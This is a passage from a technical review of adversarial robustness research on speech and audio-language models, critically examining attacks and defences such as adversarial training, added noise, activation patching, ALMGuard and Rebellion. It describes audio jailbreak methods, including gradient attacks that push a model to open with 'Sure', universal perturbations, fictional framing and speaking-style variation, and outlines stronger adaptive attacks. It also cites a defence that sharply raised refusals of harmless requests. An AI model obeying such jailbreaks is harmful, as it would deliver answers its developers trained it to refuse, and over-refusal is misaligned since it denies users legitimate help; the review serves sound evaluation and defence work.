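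Heinrich and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but their training method suggests two possible reasons. First, both versions penalised changes in the model's output, so "embedding training" changed only how the search found perturbations. Second, that search took its single step from the clean spectrogram, where the gradient of the embedding distance is zero. Small random changes to the weights during the search may have given it a direction, but a partly random one. Repeating the training with a search that starts from a random point and takes several steps would test the embedding objective more fairly.

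Unlike the improvement in clean precision, the claim of greater adversarial robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Against output attacks, it holds only at very small budgets.

An embedding attack is the right test when the embedding is the product, as in a search engine for similar sounds. It also suits AudioProtoPNet's explanations, which point to the prototypes a recording resembles. Heinrich and colleagues tried to push recordings towards randomly chosen prototypes at ε = 0.1. A combined score for precision and resistance to this attack rose from 0.27 to 0.65 as a result of output training.

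### One perturbation for many recordings

In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper used an embedding attack to control a complete audio-language model. They optimised a universal perturbation, a single signal that works when added to many recordings, using only the gradients of Qwen2-Audio's encoder. The attack moved each recording's embedding towards that of a chosen spoken phrase, because the language model's response to that phrase was predictable.

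One perturbation was made for each of three short phrases and tested on 1,000 unseen recordings from each of three datasets. The model's transcript matched the target phrase 73% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the phrase. Random noise with the same limit never succeeded.

The perturbation budget was 0.02, ten times that in the speaker-recognition tests. If the perturbation reached that limit at every sample, speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06 would have an SNR of only about 10 dB. The paper calls the perturbation imperceptible but supports this with a spectrogram, not a listening test.

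Attacking the encoder alone was 3.7 times faster per step than attacking the whole model and used half the memory. Ziv and colleagues don't report how often the whole-model attack succeeded, so their comparison doesn't show which attack was stronger.

They suggest adversarially training the encoder as a defence, but they did not test a hardened encoder. Even if this attack failed on such an encoder, the system could still be vulnerable, because the attacker could use any embedding that makes the language model output the phrase, not only the embedding of one particular recording.

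### Hardened speech and audio encoders

Current methods for hardening speech encoders follow earlier work on images. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes an image encoder so that the embedding of a perturbed image stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Other systems can then use the new encoder without retraining.

Mousavi and colleagues adapted this idea to three speech encoders: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Their heads combine several encoder layers, so the training keeps all the layers stable, with the most weight on those that change most. A separate term keeps clean embeddings near their original values. For each new task, they freeze the encoder, train a linear head on clean speech, and then increase the distance between embeddings and the decision boundaries.

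They attacked both the embedding and the output through the complete defended system, at an SNR of 30 dB. Each attack ran for 50 steps with two restarts. The table gives accuracy for wav2vec 2.0. The margin attack reduces m, the distance to the nearest boundary. The combined figure also includes an attack shaped to be harder to hear.

| Attack | Keywords | Intent of a command | Speaker | Emotion |
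|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 64.0% |
| Embedding | 76.7% | 84.6% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| Output, cross-entropy loss | 69.5% | 73.1% | 40.5% | 34.7% |
| Output, margin | 68.4% | 68.3% | 42.2% | 32.1% |
| All attacks, combined clip by clip | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |

Testing with the embedding attack alone would have overstated robust accuracy by 9 to 18 points. The defence still made a large difference, since the ordinary encoder's combined accuracy was at most 5.5% on any of these tasks. Mousavi and colleagues also checked that more steps and restarts did not lower accuracy further. These results are good evidence of partial robustness at 30 dB, although nobody else appears to have attacked these encoders.

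One of their experiments shows the same problem as the two-dimensional example. When they removed the term that preserves clean embeddings, the average shift under attack fell by 93%, compared with 82% for the full encoder training. But robust accuracy rose by only 13.5 points instead of 43.8, and clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points. An encoder can reduce its shifts by giving every recording a similar embedding, which also brings the decision boundaries closer. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that smaller shifts alone do not make an encoder robust.

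The layer where an evaluator measures the shift also matters. Training that stabilised only the final layer produced the smallest shift in that layer but the largest shifts in most earlier layers. The heads also use those earlier layers, and robust accuracy rose by only 22.6 points.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* proposes a hardened tokeniser, ROSETok, but evaluates it more narrowly. The developers trained ROSETok on noisy speech, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered by an embedding attack. They tested it by feeding its continuous vectors, taken before rounding to tokens, to a small language model that identifies the intent of a spoken command. Fine-tuning raised the score under attack from 62.4 to 77.9, and the clean score was 92.7.

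The test used the same attack as the fine-tuning, computed on other encoders, so it measures resistance to a familiar transferred attack on embeddings. The paper reports no attack that uses ROSETok's own gradients or the language model's loss, and it warns that ROSETok is not a complete defence.

Ordinary fine-tuning offers little protection. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), fine-tuning CLAP, an encoder that matches sounds with text, for 20 epochs lowered the success rate of a targeted attack only from 86.4% to 82.1%.

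Tests that attack the output can also be unreliable. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples to train a small network on top of a frozen encoder for sound, images and other data. They tested it by running AutoAttack against the classification output. On environmental sounds, the version trained with cross-entropy was 40.1% accurate on clean clips. Under attack, its accuracy rose with the perturbation budget, from 35.4% at 2/255 to 45.6% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255.

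Accuracy under a working attack should not exceed clean accuracy or rise with the perturbation budget. One likely explanation is that the test perturbations were generated using the undefended encoder. Liao, Ren and colleagues generated their training examples in advance at 8/255, and the added network may have learned to recognise perturbations of that kind. Rerunning AutoAttack on the encoder and trained network together would show how much of the 48.3% remains.

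## Adversarial training of a speech language model against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. If the model accepts speech, an attacker can record the request and add a perturbation optimised to make the model comply. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained two speech language models against this attack. They then attacked the trained models using those models' own gradients. The larger model gave a safe response to 71.2% of harmful queries under attack, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety tuning.

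This is better evidence than a transferred attack can provide, and the improvement is probably real. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the test used 66 queries, an automated judge that missed a third of the unsafe responses, and an attack with no perturbation budget.

### Training on perturbed questions

Each model's encoder turns speech into a sequence of vectors using 24 Conformer layers, which combine convolution with attention. Two convolution blocks then shorten the sequence, because speech has many more frames than a sentence has words. FLAN-T5, a text model tuned to follow instructions, generates the answer. The small model uses FLAN-T5-large, which has 800 million parameters, and the large model uses FLAN-T5-XL, which has 3 billion.

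Alexos and colleagues first trained both models to transcribe 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They then spent 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on 160,000 spoken questions with helpful answers, about 150 hours of synthetic speech. The result is the base model. From there they made two safer versions:

- Ordinary safety tuning trained the base model for 100 epochs on 6,600 harmful queries paired with refusals. These are also synthetic speech, about four hours in total.
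- Adversarial training ran for 100 epochs, alternating between the harmful queries with perturbations added and the ordinary questions without them.

Both versions used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, here of rank 16. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

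In an adversarial epoch, the attack starts from the clean recording and takes PGD steps, without projection, to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". The model then trains on the altered recording with a refusal as the correct answer. The attack uses a step size of 0.001, with 30 steps for the small model and 50 for the large one. An adversarial epoch on the large model needs 330,000 attack gradients, which helps explain why the harmful set is so small.

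This differs from the worst-case training of Mądry and colleagues, where the attack maximizes the same loss that training minimizes. Here the losses differ, because the attack is optimized to make the model agree and the training to make it refuse. The perturbation that best produces "Sure" isn't necessarily the one that best prevents a refusal, so training may never have included the worst case for its own loss.

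### Results under direct attack

The main test used 50 steps of size 0.001. The safety rate is the share of queries with a response that the judge did not label unsafe. The number of queries is in brackets. A response is relevant if it addresses the question.

| Model | Training | Helpful speech | Safety rate | Relevant | Mean steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Base | 150 hours | 4.5% (3) | 53% | 5 |
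| Small | Ordinary safety tuning | 150 hours | 7.6% (5) | 69% | 13 |
| Small | Adversarial | 25 hours | 25.8% (17) | 75% | 18 |
| Small | Adversarial | 50 hours | 33.3% (22) | 79% | 19 |
| Small | Adversarial | 150 hours | 19.7% (13) | 81% | 14 |
| Large | Base | 150 hours | 12.1% (8) | 78% | 8 |
| Large | Ordinary safety tuning | 150 hours | 48.5% (32) | 83% | 17 |
| Large | Adversarial | 25 hours | 18.2% (12) | 77% | 19 |
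| Large | Adversarial | 50 hours | 60.6% (40) | 84% | 23 |
| Large | Adversarial | 150 hours | 71.2% (47) | 86% | 19 |

Several features of this test support the claim. The attack clearly works, as it got unsafe responses from the base models on 88% to 95% of queries. Alexos and colleagues varied its strength, using up to 100 steps and five step sizes, and the adversarially trained large model did better than the safety-tuned one throughout. The adversarially trained model's safety rate fell as the attack got stronger, which should happen if the gradients are usable.

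Alexos and colleagues report a 45% to 300% relative improvement in safety. The upper end comes from the small model, which responded safely to 22 queries in its best setting, up from five. The attack still succeeded on two-thirds of the queries, so that model remains easy to jailbreak.

They also claim that adversarial training makes successful attacks take longer. For the large model in its main setting, the mean number of steps to success rose only from 17 to 19. This average leaves out the attacks that failed, so it is a weak measure of robustness. The large model trained with 25 hours of helpful speech also averaged 19 steps, although it resisted attacks on only 12 queries. Counting each failure as 50 steps would give means of at least 33 for safety tuning and 41 for adversarial training, a clearer difference.

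### What 66 queries can establish

If the 66 queries are a random sample of harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the large model's safety rate is about 59% to 81%. For the safety-tuned model it is 37% to 60%. The difference between them is 15 queries, or 22.7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 39 points if the two results are treated as independent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, so the evidence supports an improvement without fixing its size. (Both models faced the same queries, so comparing them query by query would probably narrow the interval.)

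The evidence for the small model is weaker than its best result suggests. Alexos and colleagues tried three amounts of helpful speech and appear to have compared them on the test queries themselves, which would bias the highest score upward. With 150 hours of helpful speech, the amount listed for the safety-tuned model, adversarial training led by only eight queries. The small model's three scores of 17, 22 and 13 queries also give little support to the advice that smaller models need less helpful data.

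These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of queries. Each row seems to come from a single training run, and a run with a different random seed could score differently.

It is also unclear how new the test queries were to the models. Alexos and colleagues recorded each query in two to 26 synthetic voices, then held out 66 recordings for testing. If they split the data by recording instead of by query, the models may have trained on some of the test queries in another voice.

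### Errors by the judge

A language model classified each response as safe or unsafe. To check its accuracy, four people labelled 100 responses, 25 each, and the model flagged 65% of the ones they considered unsafe. Alexos and colleagues do not report how often it flagged a safe response as unsafe.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. If the judge flags a share p of responses, catches a share r of the unsafe ones, and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the true unsafe share is

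$$u = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

For the large adversarially trained model, p is 19/66, or 28.8%. If the judge raised no false alarms and always missed 35% of unsafe responses, u would be 0.288/0.65, or 44%, and the safety rate would be about 56% instead of 71.2%. Other assumptions about the judge's errors would give very different rates.

| Unsafe responses caught | False alarms | Adversarial training | Ordinary safety tuning |
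|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 71.2% | 48.5% |
| 65% for both models | None | 55.7% | 20.7% |
| 65% for both models | 10% | 65.8% | 24.5% |
| 50% for adversarial, 80% for ordinary | None | 42.4% | 35.6% |
| 50% for adversarial, 90% for ordinary | None | 42.4% | 42.8% |

A false-alarm rate of about 14% would cancel the misses and bring the adversarially trained model back to 71.2%. The 65% is itself estimated from a small sample. The number of unsafe responses among the 100 labelled ones is not reported. If it were 40, the method of Lee and colleagues would give an interval of roughly 33% to 73% around the 56%.

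Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison between models is fair because the same judge scored them all. This holds if the judge makes the same errors on every model, in which case the correction increases the advantage of adversarial training. The last two rows of the table are the exception. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a judge that, on biology questions, could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better on another model's. Correcting both models' biology scores with the same error rates could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better.

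Safety judges vary in the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from text models under attack. On balanced sets of responses to plain harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's. The paper did not test adversarially trained models, so the direction of any bias on them is unknown.

The results of Alexos and colleagues show that the judge can't have caught a constant 65% of unsafe responses in this test. A judge with that catch rate and a lower false alarm rate should flag at most about 65% of any model's responses. This judge flagged 92% for the small safety-tuned model and 95% for the small base model. Either it caught far more than 65% of those models' unsafe responses, or it had several chances to flag each query. The second explanation is plausible, because counting the steps to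 success requires checking responses during the attack. A 65% catch rate would rise to 88% with two independent chances and 96% with three.

Repeated checking would make the 56% too pessimistic, because the judge could catch at a later step what it had missed earlier. False alarms would also have more chances to end an attack early, which would make even the 71.2% too low. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks that sample many responses can accumulate false alarms in this way. The judge's errors could therefore make the result too high or too low. Having people read the responses would be the easiest way to reduce this uncertainty, since the main comparison involves only 132 of them.

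A safe response isn't always a refusal. An attack can garble the question so badly that the model talks harmlessly about something else, and this counts towards the safety rate as a success for the defence. Since 71.2% of responses were safe and 86% were relevant, as few as 57% may have been both.

### A plateau without a budget

Alexos and colleagues deliberately left out PGD's projection step, so the perturbation can grow without limit. They report that the attack levels off at 100 steps for most models and conclude that it had converged. They cite Carlini and colleagues on this point, but under the same guidance, an unlimited attack should eventually succeed every time, so evaluators should report how much distortion it needed.

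That expectation comes from work on classifiers, but it holds here too. The attack found 19 recordings that made the large model give an unsafe response. An attacker with no limit could change each of the other 47 recordings into one of those 19. The model would then respond unsafely every time, although not always to the original question. The safety rate as defined doesn't require the response to be relevant, so its true value under an unlimited attack is zero.

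The attack's budget has no limit, so the plateau reflects how the optimiser behaves. The fixed step size may be too coarse, as it seems to have been for AudioNet, or the loss may be flat or misleading for the queries on which the attack still fails. Plotting the loss for a few of these queries and shrinking the steps towards the end of the search would help to distinguish these cases. The published curves stop at 100 steps, so they can't show whether a plateau there would last.

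The number of steps and the step size do indirectly limit the perturbation. Fifty steps of 0.001 can move a sample by at most 0.05, and 100 steps by at most 0.1. Changing the step size therefore changes the largest possible perturbation as well as how finely the attack searches. The large model's safety rate was still falling at the largest step size tested, from 77.3% at 0.0005 to 71.2% at 0.001, and nobody has reported results at 0.002.

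### Does the step size fit an SNR above 50 dB?

Alexos and colleagues justify the missing projection by saying that the perturbations were barely perceptible, with an SNR above 50 dB. Whether this is possible at a step size of 0.001 depends on the scale of the audio samples, which they don't give.

On the usual scale from −1 to 1, the first step moves essentially every sample by 0.001. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06, this gives an SNR of 35.6 dB. To stay above 50 dB after one step, the speech would need a level of about 0.32, which is far louder than most recordings. Later steps usually make the perturbation larger. Its amplitude would grow with the square root of the number of steps if each step's direction were random, and in direct proportion to the number of steps if they all went the same way.

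The table compares the two SNR estimates for speech at a level of 0.06 with the large model's safety rates after 50 steps.

| Step size | SNR after one step | SNR after 50 random steps | Ordinary safety tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 61.6 dB | 44.6 dB | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 55.6 dB | 38.6 dB | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 49.5 dB | 32.6 dB | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 41.6 dB | 24.6 dB | 60.6% | 77.3% |
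| 0.001 | 35.6 dB | 18.6 dB | 48.5% | 71.2% |

If all 50 steps of 0.001 went in the same direction, the SNR would be only 1.6 dB, with the noise almost as loud as the speech.

A different scale could explain the stated figure. Some speech encoders first rescale each recording to a root-mean-square level of 1. At that scale, the SNR would be 60 dB after one step and stay above 50 dB for about ten random steps. That is enough steps for the average successful attack on the base models, but not on the adversarially trained model, where the average was 19. Raw 16-bit values are less plausible, because fifty steps would change each sample by at most a twentieth of one unit, and saving the recording as an ordinary audio file would round the perturbation away.

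The figure may instead come from a different step size. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports the same kind of attack on very similar models. The step size was 0.00001, and the average SNR was 62 and 64 dB for the two FLAN-T5 models. If nothing else changed, steps 100 times as large would lower these values by 40 dB, to 22 and 24 dB. The random-step estimate for 19 steps of 0.001 is similar, at 22.8 dB.

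If the main attack had an SNR of around 20 dB, its perturbations were easy to hear. The large model would then have withstood a louder attack than its developers claim, but the 71.2% would not apply to barely perceptible attacks. Only the results for the smallest steps could fit an SNR near 50 dB, and in those, adversarial training led by 13 to 15 points instead of 23.

A jailbreak may not need to be quiet, since the person who wants the harmful answer usually submits the recording and there may be no listener to deceive. A limit on the loudness of the adversarial noise makes sense if the attack is hidden in somebody else's recording or if the system rejects noisy audio. Otherwise, an unlimited attack is a realistic threat, and a defence against it has to do more than resist 50 attack steps.

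### What else differed between the models

The amount of helpful speech mattered more than the choice between adversarial training and ordinary safety tuning. Reducing it from 150 hours to 25 lowered the large adversarially trained model's safety rate from 71.2% to 18.2%, below the 48.5% for ordinary safety tuning. A fair comparison therefore needs the same helpful training for both models. Alexos and colleagues list 150 hours for the safety-tuned model, but they describe its last 100 epochs as training on the harmful queries and don't mention alternating with helpful speech. Some of the 22.7-point gain from adversarial training could therefore come from extra helpful epochs. Training a safety-tuned model on the same alternating schedule, with unperturbed harmful queries, would show whether it does.

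Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the training schedule. The researchers report alternating adversarial and helpful epochs, but the published pseudocode runs an adversarial epoch whenever the epoch number is divisible by a setting that they fixed at 1. That condition holds for every epoch, so the code as printed would never run a helpful one.

With this training data, the model could also learn to refuse without understanding the question. In the adversarial epochs, only harmful recordings were perturbed. Alexos and colleagues also made the harmful recordings with two public speech synthesisers, XTTS and Bark, and the helpful ones with an in-house system. The model could learn to refuse whenever it detects a perturbation or one of those synthesisers, and the test queries have the same cues.

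Without an attack, the large adversarially trained model gave safe responses to all 66 harmful queries, so its safe responses don't depend on the perturbation alone. They could still depend on the voice. The evaluation lacks a control set of harmless questions read by XTTS and Bark, some with perturbations and some without. Recordings of people would also help. Peri and colleagues had 15 speakers read 180 harmful questions, which would have made a larger and more natural test set.

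The same control would also show whether the model refuses too much. Alexos and colleagues aimed to keep the models helpful, but they report no results on harmless questions, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety rate. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, found this problem with another defence, a defensive system prompt that they tested on ten open models. It reduced average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%.

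(The comparison of clean safety rates has a smaller problem. The rates for the small model after safety tuning and adversarial training, 85.3% and 90.7%, don't correspond to any whole number of queries out of 66. Neither do the 91.2% and 97.8% given for text-only models. Some of these figures probably come from a different set of queries.)

### Attacks that remain untried

The main test of the large model repeated the attack used in its training, with the same loss, kind of target, and number and size of steps. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the training attack, because a model can adapt to that specific attack. The sweeps vary the strength of the search but not its objective.

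The model may have learned to avoid "Sure" after a perturbed question without becoming equally resistant to other openings, so the natural next test is an attack with a different loss. The attack could lower the probability of the refusals the model learned, or aim for a response that doesn't begin with an agreeable phrase. It can succeed with any first words, because the judge only checks whether the response is unsafe.

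The attack also started from the clean recording each time, and Alexos and colleagues report no random restarts. Restarts would be especially useful for the 47 queries on which the attack failed. They also had six models available for a transfer attack but do not report trying one. Recordings that jailbreak the safety-tuned large model would be good candidates, because that model shares its encoder and language model with the defended one. If these recordings succeeded where the direct attack failed, that would suggest gradient masking. A gradient-free attack would be a further check.

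The training did not prepare the model for other kinds of attack. Feng and colleagues group jailbreaks by whether they change the wording, the way the words are spoken, the audio signal or the model's internal representations. PGD is one of the methods that change the audio signal. On their ten models, without any added defence, plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. Placing the request in a fictional story raised this to 37.6%, while trying up to 20 versions with different accents, emotions and other speaking styles raised it to 45.8%. Neither method uses gradients or adds an optimised perturbation, so success with them would be evidence only against a broader claim that the model resists jailbreaks.

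Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on these models. Feng and colleagues include the defence in their survey, but their experiments cover only an input filter and the system prompt, and they say they did not fully evaluate defences based on training. Alexos and colleagues don't mention releasing their weights or code, so another team would probably have to train a similar model first. The models' developers could run a much stronger test with little compute. Attacking all 66 queries for 1,000 steps from ten random starts would take 660,000 gradients, as many as two adversarial epochs of the large model's training.

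## Noise, activation patching and reasoning training in audio-language models

Adversarial training against audio jailbreaks takes a lot of computation, so several groups have looked for defences that need less. Peri and colleagues called adversarial training impractical for language models and added random noise to the input instead, though a year later some of them worked on the adversarial training described by Alexos and colleagues. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) overwrites some of the model's internal activations as it runs. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds the same defensive perturbation to every input. *Rebellion* (Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model to reason about safety even when something disturbs its internal representations.

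Each of these papers reports an attack success rate of about 1% to 3% in at least one test. The table separates attacks that ignored the defence from attacks on the defended model.

| Defence and model | No defence | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise at 24 dB, FLAN-T5 | 90.9% | 2.5% | 68.2% |
| Activation patching, Qwen2-Audio | 79.5% | 0.95% | Not reported |
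| ALMGuard, LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 2.9% | 66–69% |
| Rebellion, Qwen2-Audio, 3-second attack | 26.25% | Not reported | 1.25% |
| Rebellion, Qwen2-Audio, 12.5-second attack | 90% | Not reported | 32.5% |

For Rebellion, the "no defence" model had the same reasoning training without the extra protection. The papers used different questions, attacks and judges, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

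### Random noise

The defence in SpeechGuard adds white noise to the recording once, at an SNR between 24 and 60 dB. Peri and colleagues describe it as a simplified form of randomised smoothing, without the majority vote over many noisy copies and so without the guarantee of robustness that the vote provides.

They first made adversarial recordings for four undefended models, then added the noise. Attack success fell from 90–94% to 0–8%. Even noise at 60 dB was enough, although only slightly louder than the perturbations, which averaged 62 to 68 dB. The attack stops at the first unsafe and relevant response, so a small disturbance makes most of its recordings fail.

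The adaptive test is in the appendix and covers one model, with noise at 24 dB. The attacker knew about the noise, used steps ten times as large, and had up to 100 of them. Success rose from 2.5% to 68.2%. (The rates with and without the defence would fit 120 and 160 successes on 176 recordings. If that is right, the 95% confidence interval for the 68.2% is about 61% to 75%.)

The paper doesn't mention averaging the gradient over noise draws (EOT). In the earlier speaker-recognition tests, results for noise added to the waveform didn't settle until about 50 draws per step, so the paper's search for attacks was probably weak. Peri and colleagues say that an attacker with more than 100 steps might succeed more often. Running 1,000 steps with 50 draws on 176 recordings would take 8.8 million gradients, the same number as 27 epochs of adversarial training for the large model that Alexos and colleagues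 trained.

The 68.2% figure may also overstate the attack's success. If it counts a success at any point during the attack, each recording had up to 100 chances to succeed through a lucky noise draw. Replaying the finished recordings with fresh noise would show how many work reliably.

A second team, Jin and colleagues, also found that added noise stops few adaptive attacks. On LLaMA-Omni, the attack success rate was above 70% with noise, compared with 78.1% for the undefended model.

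Peri and colleagues also argue that the noise forces the attacker to use a louder perturbation. The average SNR of the perturbation fell from 60 dB without the defence to 10 dB with it, and at 10 dB the perturbation has about a third of the speech's amplitude. The 10 dB figure is hard to reconcile with the attack settings. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, 100 steps of 0.0001 can change a sample by at most 0.01, so the SNR can't fall below 15.6 dB for speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.06. Reaching 10 dB would take speech at about half that level or less, and almost every step would have to push each sample in the same direction. That is unlikely because the gradient changes with every noise draw.

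One possible explanation is that the attack code kept the defence's noise in the recording after each step. Twenty-five independent draws at 24 dB add up to noise at 10 dB. The paper doesn't describe its code in enough detail to confirm this, so the extra loudness should be measured again on the attacker's perturbation alone.

The noise also made the models less helpful. With noise at 30 dB, the share of harmless questions they answered helpfully fell from 42% to 30% for the FLAN-T5 model and from 81% to 69% for the best model. The paper gives no helpfulness result for 24 dB, the level used in the adaptive test. Random noise alone could jailbreak SpeechGPT, a public model with weaker safety training. For 20% to 22% of the questions that SpeechGPT had handled safely, at least one of three noisy copies produced an unsafe answer, so adding noise to protect such a model could make it less safe.

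### Activation patching

Djanibekov and colleagues assume that a perturbation works through a limited set of neurons that are unusually sensitive to noise. Their main defence, activation patching, has three stages:

1. Run the model on the suspicious recording and on a cleaner version of it, and measure how much each neuron's activation differs on average.
2. Select the neurons that differ most, for example the top 5% to 20% in the language model.
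3. Run the model on the suspicious recording again, replacing the activations of those neurons with the ones from the cleaner version.

The attack used PGD with a limit of 0.05 per sample and up to 1,000 steps. It succeeded on 79.5% of 738 recordings, made from 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices. With the top 20% of the language model's neurons patched, 99.05% of the responses counted as safe. With patching in the audio encoder, 99.86% did.

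These results come from recordings optimised against the undefended Qwen2-Audio, and the paper contains no adaptive test. The recordings also seem to have been easy to disrupt, since a standard noise-reduction algorithm stopped the attack 99.2% of the time and white noise 97.6%. Because these alternatives worked nearly every time, the test can't show that patching is more robust than they are.

The safety test also used the original recording, from before the attacker changed it, as the cleaner version. Djanibekov and colleagues did this to keep the quality of the noise reduction from affecting the result. But no real defender would have the original, and anyone who did could give it to the model and ignore the altered copy.

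In the tests of ordinary usefulness, the noise-reduction algorithm produced the cleaner version, as it would in practice. The model's answers scored an average of 6.83 out of 10 for quality with patching, 6.77 with no defence and 6.28 with noise reduction alone. But the 99.05% safety rate was measured on a different system, and the paper gives no safety rate for this one, which is the one a developer could deploy.

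The judge used phrase matching. It counted a response as a jailbreak if it contained an agreeable phrase such as "Sure" and no refusal phrase, so a garbled answer counted as safe. Another of the paper's defences, which adds a constant to sensitive neurons in the audio encoder, scored 100% for safety but raised the model's word error rate on clean speech from 2.64% to 85.93%. Djanibekov and colleagues warn that safety scores can be inflated in this way.

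An adaptive attack would optimise through the whole procedure. If D is the noise-reduction algorithm, F the patched model, and t the response the attacker wants, it solves

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(F(x+\delta,\; D(x+\delta)),\; t\big)$$

The attacker can treat the selected neurons as fixed during each step and use BPDA for any part of D that blocks the gradient. An evaluator could start with a simpler attack on the model with noise reduction but no patching. A perturbation that survives D affects both versions of the recording, so patching would replace one set of corrupted activations with another.

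### A defensive perturbation

ALMGuard uses an adversarial method for defence. Jin and colleagues ran PGD to find one perturbation that makes the model refuse jailbreaks, then added it to the log-mel features of every recording. They optimised it on 50 harmful requests, each altered by three kinds of attack.

A perturbation across the whole spectrum raised Qwen2-Audio's transcription WER from 6.85% to 26.85%. Limiting the perturbation to 48 of the 128 mel bands brought WER down to 8.70%. These were the bands where the gradient of the refusal loss was largest relative to the gradient of a transcription loss.

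In their audit of frequency claims, Chen and colleagues removed those bands from an attacker's perturbation. The attack then succeeded 15% of the time, compared with an average of 17% when they removed random sets of frequencies with the same energy. They call this result inconclusive. The experiment examines which parts of the attack matter and doesn't test ALMGuard itself.

The main result is that the average success rate of AdvWave, which here appends an optimised sound to the request, fell from 53.5% to 4.6% across four models. On LLaMA-Omni alone, it fell from 78.1% to 2.9%.

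For the adaptive test, also on LLaMA-Omni, Jin and colleagues added the defensive perturbation at every step of the attack's optimisation. They report that ALMGuard then lowered attack success by 11.9% compared with the original attack. The remaining success rate is about 66% if they mean percentage points, or 69% if they mean a relative reduction. With each of the other five defences tested, the rate stayed above 70%. ALMGuard was therefore the best of the six, but a success rate of about two-thirds doesn't support the paper's claim of "strong robustness against adaptive attacks".

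This result is to be expected, because adding a fixed set of numbers to the features doesn't block or randomise the gradient. The attacker is still attacking an ordinary model, with all its inputs shifted by a known amount.

Even the remaining advantage may be smaller than it looks. When Jin and colleagues included a smoothing filter in the optimisation, the attack succeeded more often than it had with no defence. The original attack on the undefended model was therefore weaker than it could have been, and the adaptive attack on ALMGuard may have been too. All the results come from single runs.

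The choice of judge affects the results here too. Chen and colleagues gave LLaMA-Omni 520 harmful requests with no perturbation, and their judge, a language model, labelled 41% of the responses as jailbreaks. Djanibekov and colleagues report 0% for the same model on unperturbed requests from the same collection. Jin and colleagues don't report this baseline, so a reader can't tell how much of the 66% to 69% is due to the attack.

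### Training against shifted representations

Rebellion is for audio reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 harmful questions with reasoning that leads to a refusal, and on 2,000 ordinary questions. This training stopped all plain harmful requests but not AdvWave. They noticed that AdvWave shifts the model's internal representations and conjectured that this shift causes the jailbreak.

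Their objective resembles the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, except that the worst case is a disturbance u to the representations and not a change to the sound:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert u \rVert \le \rho} \; \alpha\, f_u(w;\, D_{\text{safety}}) + (1-\alpha)\, f(w;\, D_{\text{benign}})$$

Here w is the model's weights and f is its loss on each set of questions. The subscript u means that the disturbance is present, and ρ is the disturbance's maximum size. α, 0.5 by default, balances safety against ordinary usefulness. Training approximates the inner maximum with one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the safety loss fastest.

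A one-step search can badly underestimate the worst case, as it did for one of the adversarially trained speaker recognisers. ρ also doesn't correspond to any limit on the sound. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the shifts AdvWave causes in the finished model are smaller than ρ, which would directly test their explanation.

The evaluation is stronger than the one for patching, because Huang and colleagues used white-box AdvWave attacks to generate new recordings for each model they tested. With a three-second attack sound, 1.25% of the responses were harmful. All the rates are multiples of 1.25%, so the test probably used 80 recordings, one of which succeeded. The true rate could then be as high as about 7%.

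Three seconds of sound was too short for a full-strength attack. Doubling the length raised the attack's success rate on the model with ordinary reasoning training from 26.25% to 85%. On Rebellion, the rate rose from 1.25% to 8.75%, then to 28.75% and 32.5% as the sound grew to 12.5 seconds. The figure to report for Rebellion is 32.5%, which is a large improvement over the 90% success rate on the model with ordinary reasoning training at the same length. The rate was still rising at the longest length, and the paper doesn't state how many steps the attack ran.

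The attack's target was also poorly suited to this defence. AdvWave aimed to make the model skip its reasoning and begin its answer with "Sure". With the longest sound, 65% of the answers began that way, twice the share that were harmful. In the answers that began with "Sure" but were not harmful, the model agreed at first, then started reasoning again and refused. Huang and colleagues call this "think twice" and present it as a strength.

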